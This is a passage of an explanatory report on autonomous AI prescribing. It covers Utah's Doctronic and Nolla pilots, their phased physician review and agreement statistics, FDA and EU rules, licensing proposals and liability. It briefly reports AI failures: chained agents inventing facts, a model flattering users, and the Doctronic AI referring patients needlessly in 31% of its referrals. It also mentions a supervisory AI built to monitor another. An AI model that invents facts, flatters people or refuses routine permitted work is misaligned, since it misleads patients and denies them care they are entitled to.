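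It is risky to test software on healthy patients and then extend it to sick ones. Participants in PHTI's workshop disagreed about which group to start with, because low-risk patients are safer to experiment on while high-risk patients have more to gain. Either choice can be reasonable, but a good result in one group doesn't establish that the software is reliable in the other. A developer can gather evidence on sicker patients sooner by recruiting more of them, such as people with kidney disease.

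Evidence that was sound when researchers collected it may no longer apply after a distribution shift. A new scanner, a new guideline or a different mix of patients can make the software less accurate without lowering its confidence scores. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence score to a patient from an unfamiliar setting as to a textbook case. The hospital therefore can't rely on those scores to detect a shift and needs to compare incoming patients with those in the original tests.

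Software errors are also more likely to be correlated than doctors' errors. Among 1,000 doctors, some will mishandle an unusual drug combination and others won't, but a single program treating all their patients may make the same mistake for everyone with that combination. Even if the expected harm were equal, the software could injure hundreds of people before anybody saw the pattern. A shared fault is easier to correct once found, since one repair protects every patient. But correlation makes a clean record less reassuring, because the 3/*n* rule assumes independent cases. Error-free results on 3,000 renewals for 300 similar patients are much weaker evidence than the same results for 3,000 varied patients.

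Linking several AI agents can also multiply errors. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe research in which agents that rarely invented facts on their own did so at rates approaching 14% when linked in a chain. Testing each agent separately would have missed this increase, because it arose from later agents building on the mistakes of earlier ones.

Updates are the hardest problem for language models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that companies release new versions, hospitals adjust the instructions and the documents a system consults change. A clinic that makes 500 decisions a month would need five years to collect 30,000, and its supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. PHTI's participants doubted that anyone could run a randomised trial for every version. Even with repeated non-inferiority trials, five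 successive versions could each be up to one point worse than the last and still pass.

PHTI's report describes an alternative in which a company proves its method once, such as its rules for adjusting doses safely, and then shows only that each new version of the software follows that method. This is reasonable if the rules are fixed and the update changes only how the software communicates with patients. It is much less convincing if a language model makes the decision itself, because a new version may appear to follow the same method but produce different decisions for some patients.

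A better test would run the old and new versions silently on the same patients. If they made identical decisions in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, the update could have changed the risk only in the other 100, and doctors could review all of those. The old version's record would still apply to most decisions. This test wouldn't work as well for a system that talks with patients, since the new version might ask a different question and change what the patient says next.

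### Removing the clinician in stages

Many people who want autonomous AI expect it to become independent gradually. Participants in PHTI's workshop compared this to training a junior doctor. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a scheme in which the software first only flags problems, then makes recommendations that humans review, and finally acts within narrow limits under continued supervision. They offer no data showing that the scheme works, but under it clinicians can protect patients by approving each decision while the hospital collects the thousands of cases it needs to assess reliability.

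To get good evidence from testing the software under supervision, the hospital should record the software's decisions before the clinician changes them, and judge those originals. Otherwise it will measure how safe the software and clinician are together. Clinics could also pool their results, provided they use the same version of the software and somebody carefully reviews every decision. Sixty clinics making 500 decisions each per month would reach 30,000 in a month.

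Each stage should also have a rule for returning to the previous one. A hospital might again require a doctor's approval for patients with kidney disease after two serious errors in that group, while leaving the software to act alone for the others. It should set such rules in advance, because once it has moved its doctors to other work, it will have a strong reason to explain the errors away. Utah's prescribing pilot relaxes doctors' review after a set number of renewals, so that number largely determines how much risk remains unknown at that point.

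## What has Utah's trial of AI prescribing shown?

Utah's trial has shown that doctors usually agree when an AI recommends renewing a routine prescription. It can't yet show whether the AI is safe without a doctor's review, because there is no public record of a renewal reaching a pharmacy before a doctor approved it.

The trial involves Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the country's first state-approved program to let an AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and let another company's AI start patients on acne treatment, with doctors checking each prescription.

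### How the sandbox works

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a program that temporarily suspends certain rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can suspend a rule only if the agency that regulates the field, which for medicine is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also signs. Each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, and either the office or the company can end it at any time.

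The state posted Doctronic's contract as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but all the parties had signed it in October 2025. In it, the licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a prescription renewal. The promise covers nothing else Doctronic does, and it doesn't change federal law or patients' right to sue.

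### What happens to one request

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes. They range from vitamins and melatonin to blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The list has no controlled substances, and the state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug.

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure takes lisinopril, which is on the list, and has no refills left. She opens an account, and an outside company verifies her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle or its label, and the software reads her name, the drug and the dose. Doctronic checks her prescription history through Surescripts, a network that pharmacies and doctors use. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, her request goes to a doctor.

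Otherwise, the AI asks her how she takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and anything else she takes, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. It then compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician in person or by video.

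The AI can't change her dose. If her readings still average 152 over 94, she may need more lisinopril, but the AI can only refer her to someone who can prescribe it. The AI's task is much narrower than the blood pressure treatment PHTI uses to illustrate its levels of autonomy, in which the software adjusts the dose.

Most of the safety checks also depend on what she says. The photograph and the prescription history can confirm which drug she takes, but neither can show that she has been dizzy since her last renewal.

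### When doctors stop checking first

The agreement sets out three phases of review by licensed doctors.

| Phase | Patients covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gave the figure as 250 patients, which matches the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described Phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to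 review every case in that phase.

The state later changed the first threshold to roughly what Becker's had reported. Each group of medications now moves to Phase 2 separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the AI office has given its approval. This is stricter because antidepressant renewals, for example, no longer count toward moving blood thinners to Phase 2. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, moving all of them to Phase 2 would take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

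In another way, the new rule may be looser, because it counts prescriptions and the old one counted patients. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. A patient who takes three blood pressure drugs could count three times towards the 250, although all three renewals depend on the same medical history. Even if 250 unrelated renewals produced no serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of such errors would still be about 1.2%, as explained in the previous section.

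The agreement also sets no minimum for the rates Doctronic must report: how often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. A group could reach 250 prescriptions with doctors disputing one renewal in ten, and the office would have to decide whether that was good enough.

### What the 72%, 91% and 97% measure

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new blood tests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Press reports also give figures of 91% and 97%, which are two ways of counting how often doctors agreed with the recommended renewals. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 cases.

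| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended a renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second thought the renewal was appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor supported the renewal | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 655 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 91%. At least one of two doctors agreed with 698, or 97%. The second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the other 655 and questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have supported only about 86% of the AI's renewals.

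Some of the disagreement probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible comparison, since no AI could satisfy two doctors who disagree. But the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient about fainting, every doctor who read the record might wrongly approve the renewal.

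The doctors also worked with Doctronic, and they were reviewing decisions the AI had already made, which can make reviewers more likely to agree. The state has begun an independent review of the data. That review would be most useful if its doctors questioned some of the patients themselves before seeing the AI's recommendations.

The mistakes doctors caught seem to have been mild. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that the disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. However, Doctronic supplied the risk ratings and has to report only the harms it learns about. A patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company that renewed her prescription. The office also said that outside security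 testing had found potential vulnerabilities, but that safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That could save doctors time, but the AI would have to distinguish the 87 patients it had referred needlessly from the 193 it was right to refer. If it simply became more willing to approve, it would also renew prescriptions for some of the 193. The 91% agreement rate was measured before any such change, so Doctronic would need to measure it again afterwards.

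### An older figure of 99%

Supporters of the trial have also cited agreement of more than 99% between the AI and clinicians, from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits whose authors include both of Doctronic's founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's better in 36.1% of cases.

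Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce presented the figure as agreement on prescriptions, and that critics objected that the finding wasn't peer-reviewed. A bigger problem is that the study tested a different task. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal requires deciding whether a drug the patient has taken for months is still right. The trial's 91% is more relevant and noticeably lower.

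### What the later phases would change

In the May results, neither doctor supported 22 of the 720 AI-recommended renewals in the table, or about 3%. Some of those 22 may have been safe anyway. In Phase 1, a doctor can stop a doubtful renewal before the patient gets the drug. In Phase 2, the doctor would see it only after the prescription had gone to the pharmacy. In Phase 3, doctors might not see it at all. If they checked a random 10% of the 720 renewals, they would expect to see about two of the 22.

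The trial has produced little evidence yet about benefits. Doctronic argues that easier renewals would help people keep taking their drugs, and Pavelle says that failing to take them causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, but the trial hasn't shown that it reduces that number. In its status report, the office had only anecdotes about advantages such as service in several languages and at any hour, and it was leaving most measures of benefit for later phases. Those measures will be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people who renew prescriptions online may already be more reliable about taking their drugs than people who don't.

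### Has any renewal gone out without a doctor's approval?

The trial began in Phase 1, and the state confirmed in April that it was still in that phase. After the May results came out, Fierce Healthcare also described it as in Phase 1 and quoted Pavelle as saying that there were still "doctors in the loop". Early reports had wrongly suggested that the AI was already prescribing alone. Becker's Hospital Review, for example, wrote in January that the program let AI renew prescriptions "without physician involvement".

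The state's later *Frequently Asked Questions* describes what an AI may do in Phase 2 but doesn't report that any group of Doctronic's drugs has reached it. The first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the trial needed another state decision to continue.

The trial is widely known as a test of autonomous prescribing, but all its published results come from assistive AI. The AI collected information and recommended a renewal, and a doctor decided whether to send it.

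### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its chair, Alan Smith, said at the board's March meeting that he feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office to call for the program's immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for years.

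The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. Officials also complained that the board should have made such a recommendation in a public meeting, and noted that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter.

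The doctors' approval was a good reason not to stop the trial that week, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, when patients would receive drugs that no doctor had approved for them. If every renewal needs a doctor's judgment, a successful Phase 1 can't justify removing the doctor.

The board's account of refills is probably too favourable to ordinary care. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that covering clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without contacting the prescriber. An AI that asks a patient about side effects and drug interactions may be more thorough than a busy doctor who clicks "approve". The office concedes that pharmacists may know the patient and can talk to her face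 to face.

The dispute has since become less hostile. In June, the board discussed the trial with the AI office and outside experts. One member, James Sutton, objected that the discussion had started with how to do this rather than whether to do it (Utah Medical Board, 2026). A week later, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals.

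### The missing laboratory results

In August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Doctronic's system may not have access to patients' laboratory results. Their criticism is more specific than the board's, and the state's own documents support much of it.

Doctronic checks a prescription history that shows which drugs the patient has received. In its memorandum, the office lists what a full medical record might add, including kidney and thyroid tests, blood pressure readings from a clinic, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. It accepts that this information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the trial covers.

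The gap could hurt the woman on lisinopril. The AI asks whether she has had her blood tests, and she truthfully says yes. If her potassium was high and nobody has told her, her answer makes the renewal look safer than it is. The doctor who reviews the AI's notes won't know either unless he asks for the result. In the May data, reviewing doctors sometimes wanted confirmatory lab results before approving a renewal, so their review in Phase 1 has caught this weakness in at least some cases.

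The office considered three options. The strictest would have barred a renewal unless Doctronic obtained the patient's medical record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. The loosest would have changed nothing. The office recommended the middle option, in which Doctronic encourages patients to share their records or book the appointment and asks those who decline for a reason. It worried that the strictest option would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

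That worry seems overstated, because under the strict rule those patients could have taken the free appointment instead. A better objection is that a video appointment doesn't produce a blood test either, and for some drugs a recent result is the only adequate check.

The drug list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and doctors normally use blood tests to monitor patients on both. Yet the office's main defence is that the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum itself describes kidney function as relevant to metformin. It also proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at about 90 days.

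The office proposed similar rules for other risky drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce blood clotting, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was worrying. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file. In July, Smith warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The proposals would make the system safer by making it less autonomous for the patients most at risk.

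### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's AI can recommend a drug the patient isn't already taking, which Doctronic's can't. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported the approval on October 5 and gave a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI assesses a patient's acne and chooses among treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause serious birth defects.

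Starting treatment is usually a harder decision than renewing it, but choosing the wrong acne cream does much less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner. The state also sets "hard stops" that require the AI to turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or certain other health problems.

The conditions for reducing supervision are clearer than Doctronic's:

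| Stage | Physician review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy | At least 95% agreement with the AI and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions every week, after they have gone out | The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no figure |
| 3 | Physicians audit at least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement | None |

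How the state counts agreement could decide whether Nolla passes. Doctronic would fail the same test if only the first doctor's verdict counted (91% agreement), but would pass if a second opinion were included (97%). Using two physicians could make Nolla's test harder to pass. If each agreed with the AI 97% of the time and their objections were unrelated, both would agree with it in only about 94% of cases.

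The AI must not miss any hard stops, but ordinary cases may test this poorly. If 300 people use the service and 15 of them should be turned away, an AI that catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 18%, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule. The state plans to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards. The auditors could supply hundreds of invented patients who are pregnant or too young, which would be a much better test than waiting for enough real patients like these to sign up.

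Nolla's rules also require the company to report a severe harm or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. This automatic return to physician approval matters more than the exact percentage in the table, because it commits the state to restoring supervision before an incident happens, when the company would have a strong incentive to argue that the case was exceptional.

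### Legion, August AI and the next proposals

Legion Health and August AI have agreements for refills only. Like Doctronic, they can't start a drug or change a dose, and a physician must approve each refill in the first phase. The three pilots have separate drug lists, which range from about 20 drugs to about 200. August AI's pilot was new in October, along with Nolla's and one for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, both established hospital systems, have also signed on.

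The AI office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals. The state could learn far more from these than from Doctronic alone, but only if every company counts agreement, deferrals and safety concerns the same way. Otherwise, a company that reports the first doctor's verdict would look worse than one that reports the more favourable of two doctors' verdicts, even if its software were safer.

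## Who licenses an autonomous system, and who answers for its errors?

No single authority in the United States licenses an AI that prescribes on its own. The FDA authorises medical devices, including much medical software, while the states license the people who practise medicine. Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers only the state's role, and only for a limited time. If an autonomous AI injures a patient, a court will have few precedents for deciding who should pay.

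An autonomous prescriber arguably falls under both systems because it does the work of both a practitioner and a device. A surgeon, for example, needs a state licence, and her robot needs the FDA's permission. IT Brief UK reports that Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thinks states could regulate Doctronic's system because it renews prescriptions and so functions as a practitioner. He also noted that the FDA claims authority over AI that diagnoses, treats or prevents disease.

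### Removing the doctor changes the software's legal status

In 2016, Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's current guidance on that exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. Software must meet four conditions to be excluded. The table shows how they apply to two programs for the woman with high blood pressure.

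| Condition | Suggests a dose to her doctor | Tells her to change her dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images or continuous signals | Probably met, if it uses occasional readings | Probably met, if it uses occasional readings |
| Works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results | Met | Met |
| Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Met, if it offers her doctor options | Not met |
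| Lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation | Met, if it shows its data and reasoning | Not met |

The two programs could run on identical code, but the last two conditions require a health professional, so software that acts without one can't meet them. The FDA also states that software giving recommendations to patients is a device.

The FDA is more lenient when a doctor is present. Software that gives her only one answer fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't plan to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It is stricter about urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry can't check the software's reasoning and automation bias gets worse. A doctor with 100 renewals to approve in a day may have the same problem. The exemption depends on whether the software lets a doctor check its reasoning,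 but the evidence on vigilance suggests that doctors often won't check it.

### The FDA has left Utah alone

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Doctronic's system meets the FDA's definition of a device. Yet the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot by April, according to his *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), and Doctronic said it hadn't been in contact with the agency. In July, the company's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. By then, the FDA had indicated that it planned a hands-off approach, according to the AP's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

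Utah's agreement doesn't require Doctronic to satisfy the FDA before the system expands (The Next Web, 2026). Schiller thinks the FDA might keep deferring to the states, as it has with medical marijuana. But a company that relies on the agency's silence is taking a risk, since the FDA could later demand changes. The agency has already objected to a blood-pressure feature from Whoop, which makes wearable sensors.

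Federal misbranding law also requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe a prescription drug. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that raises this issue. Utah can promise not to punish Doctronic for unlicensed practice, but it can't change the federal definition of a valid prescription. This hardly matters while a doctor approves every renewal. It could matter more in Phase 2, when doctors no longer approve renewals first and a pharmacy could be filling a prescription that no licensed person had authorised.

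### Has the FDA authorised a language model to treat patients?

An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press in July that the agency hadn't authorised any AI chatbots. A month earlier, however, UpDoc (2026) had announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software that uses language models to deal directly with patients. In the company's example, its platform detects that a diabetic patient's glucose is drifting, adjusts her insulin within limits a physician has approved, and triggers a follow-up test, all without an appointment.

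The two statements may be compatible. The FDA might not call the product a chatbot if a language model holds the conversation and fixed rules determine the dose. UpDoc plans to separate the two in this way in a heart failure system it is developing with federal money. A company's platform can also include functions outside its FDA clearance. UpDoc says a physician still sets the limits, so the product resembles PHTI's supervised autonomy. The clearance is weak evidence that the FDA would let a language model choose treatments on its own.

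ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, is trying to produce a stronger case. It has hired three teams, including UpDoc, to build an AI that looks after heart failure patients between visits and can provide some care autonomously. A team at Stanford will build a second AI to watch the first for unsafe recommendations. The developers must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts, and Johns Hopkins' Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. That evaluation will be especially important for the supervisory AI, because two language models may miss the same errors.

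In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper proposed judging risk on two scales, clinical significance and autonomy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A health risk score would sit near the bottom of the autonomy scale and prescribing near the top. Before sale, a product would undergo a "competency assessment" loosely based on medical training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

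Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if monitoring is closer afterwards. This could get useful software to patients sooner, but only intensive monitoring would make up for the missing evidence. As an earlier section showed, an audit of a small sample can take many months to find even one harmful decision.

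The paper sets no rules. The FDA received hundreds of comments on it (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Rick Abramson, who runs the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

### The bill to let AI prescribe

H.R. 238, the U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would address the federal prescribing problem by letting AI count as a "practitioner". The AI would need both authority to prescribe under a state statute and FDA approval, clearance or authorisation. The bill was introduced in the House in January 2025 and was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee in late July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

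Bressman sees the bill as a sign that the law is unsettled until Congress acts. Its supporters could answer that it only "clarifies" existing law, the word used in its official description. The bill would be stricter than Utah's sandbox in one respect, because Doctronic would need the FDA's authorisation. An AI could prescribe only in states that had allowed it. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that the bill could still displace state experiments like Utah's.

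### A medical licence for software

In *JAMA* in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel argued that device regulation suits narrow tools and proposed that autonomous AI earn a licence, much as doctors do. Emanuel also co-wrote the later essay predicting that AI will do better without doctors, so at least one of the three wants autonomy to succeed.

Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of an AI that provides primary care at a rural clinic:

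1. The AI takes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does in residency. Clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but still need a clinician to prescribe.
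4. It has to renew the licence every year or two, with monitoring in between.

A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the licensing system, paid for by developers' fees. Its certification would bind the states, which would still decide matters such as what licensed AI may do and how closely people must supervise it. Only Congress could set this up, because an executive order can't override state law by itself.

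The exam is the weakest step. Bressman supports licensing but no longer considers a board-style exam a meaningful test, because a model can do well on one and still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably with patients. The supervised period is much more useful if it includes enough patients to reveal rare errors.

Unlike a doctor, software can also change completely overnight after it passes the exam, because the developer can replace the whole model. A year-long licence might therefore cover several versions, only one of which took the exam. Regulators could license a particular version and require the developer to compare each update with it, as described earlier, before patients use the update. This would delay improvements as well as harmful changes.

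Medical licensing also assumes that a bad practitioner harms a limited number of people. If a fault endangers 1 patient in 1,000, a doctor with that fault and 2,000 patients would endanger two of them, but software with two million patients would endanger 2,000, possibly before its license first came up for renewal. An annual check is too slow to prevent that. The regulator would need the power to suspend the software everywhere within hours, and clinics would need enough staff to take over its patients.

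A doctor who might lose her licence has a personal reason to be careful, but software doesn't. Verdicchio and Perin argue that suspending, reprogramming or banning an AI makes sense only as a way to prevent more harm, and that people must bear the duties and the blame. Assigning these may be hard when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third supplies add-ons, a problem Penn LDI raises about device regulation. Licensing wouldn't solve this unless one company had to hold the licence and accept responsibility for the whole product.

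Another version of the proposal would keep the FDA in charge of testing before release, so that developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states, and leave continuing oversight to state medical boards. Pearson, in *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*, attributes this version to Julia Hinkley, a policy director at the Penn institute. It would rely more on existing regulators, but the boards would have to learn to evaluate software.

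Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license autonomous AI, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. The institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) has three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and gives the regulator 90 days to decide on a complete application. In the version with a governing board, any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market needs a two-thirds vote. That would protect companies from doctors who want to keep out competitors, but it would also let a minority of the board block a restriction after patients had been harmed.

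### Europe requires oversight, not a signature

The European Union also separates devices from practitioners. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment nearly always needs a certificate from an independent body, and the requirements rise with the harm a wrong decision could do. Software can be certified even if it acts alone. ChestLink, DERM and Vara's mammography software all have European certification.

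Prescribing is harder to automate under EU law. The EU's medicines code defines a prescription as a document issued by a qualified professional, and national governments decide who qualifies. Certifying blood pressure software therefore wouldn't allow it to prescribe.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need independent certification. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop it.

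Article 14 doesn't forbid autonomy or require a person to approve each output. Under the article, oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks and level of autonomy, which would make little sense if autonomy were illegal. When software identifies people from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That special rule would be unnecessary if Article 14 already required approval of every output.

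Article 14 requires what this reference calls a human on the loop. A system that nobody monitors would almost certainly violate it. It is less clear whether a monthly audit of 5% of decisions counts as effective oversight, because the auditors would see most harmful decisions too late to reverse them, if they saw them at all.

These duties don't apply yet. A law in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

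The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, but it has exceptions, including one for explicit consent. Verdicchio and Perin therefore go too far when they read EU law as already ruling out fully automated decisions. A patient who consents can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

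### One wrong renewal

Suppose a 70-year-old man asks an AI to renew his prescription for a blood thinner. He mentions that his stools have turned black, which can indicate stomach bleeding. The AI misses this warning sign and recommends a renewal. Two weeks later he is in hospital with severe bleeding.

To win an ordinary negligence case in the United States, he would have to show that somebody owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure injured him. The table shows how his case might change if no doctor approved the renewal. The details vary by state, and courts have barely begun to apply these rules to medical AI.

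| Possible defendant | A doctor approved the renewal | No doctor saw the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can argue that the doctor had the final say | Likely to be the main target |
| Supervising physician | Likely to be the main target | Liable, if at all, for supervising the system badly |
| Clinic | Usually answers for a doctor it employs | Answers for how it chose and monitored the software |
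| Pharmacy | Answers for dangers the pharmacist should have noticed | The same, and may have filled an invalid prescription |

If a doctor approved the renewal, the man would probably sue her first. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems it causes, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). His case would be strong if the AI's notes mentioned the black stools and she approved the renewal anyway. If the AI left them out, she could argue that any careful doctor would have approved the renewal based on what she saw, and the blame would shift towards the developer.

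If the doctor reviews the note on the patient's renewal the next day and does nothing, she could share responsibility for the bleeding that followed. If she reads it after he reaches hospital, her review couldn't have prevented the injury. If his renewal is among the 90% or more that nobody audits in the final phase, no individual doctor made a decision about him.

The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will have the same responsibility as a doctor who signs. The man could argue that the developer was careless in designing or testing the AI, for example because it never tested whether the AI recognised signs of bleeding, or because it knew of similar mistakes and didn't fix them. He could also claim that the software was a defective product, though American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.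 A new EU directive says that it does, and covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient there will have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the developer was careless.

The transcript would help him by showing exactly what he told the AI. Proving why the AI ignored it could be harder. A language model can answer the same question differently on another day, and the developer may have replaced that version by the time the case reaches court. Regulators could help by requiring companies to keep each version they have used on patients.

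A clinic that bought the software might argue that it relied on an authorised product. That defence would be weaker if the clinic never checked how the software performed on its own patients, or ignored warnings from its staff. In Utah, Doctronic makes the software and also runs the telehealth service whose doctors review renewals, so the developer and the clinic are largely the same company. A hospital that buys from an outside firm would depend much more on the liability terms in its contract.

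The pharmacist would have the best defence, because he never saw the conversation. He might still be at fault if his own records showed that the man had just collected a drug that is dangerous to take with a blood thinner. Utah's pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a doctor, so the man's lawyers could argue that the pharmacist should have been more careful.

### Should the developer pay?

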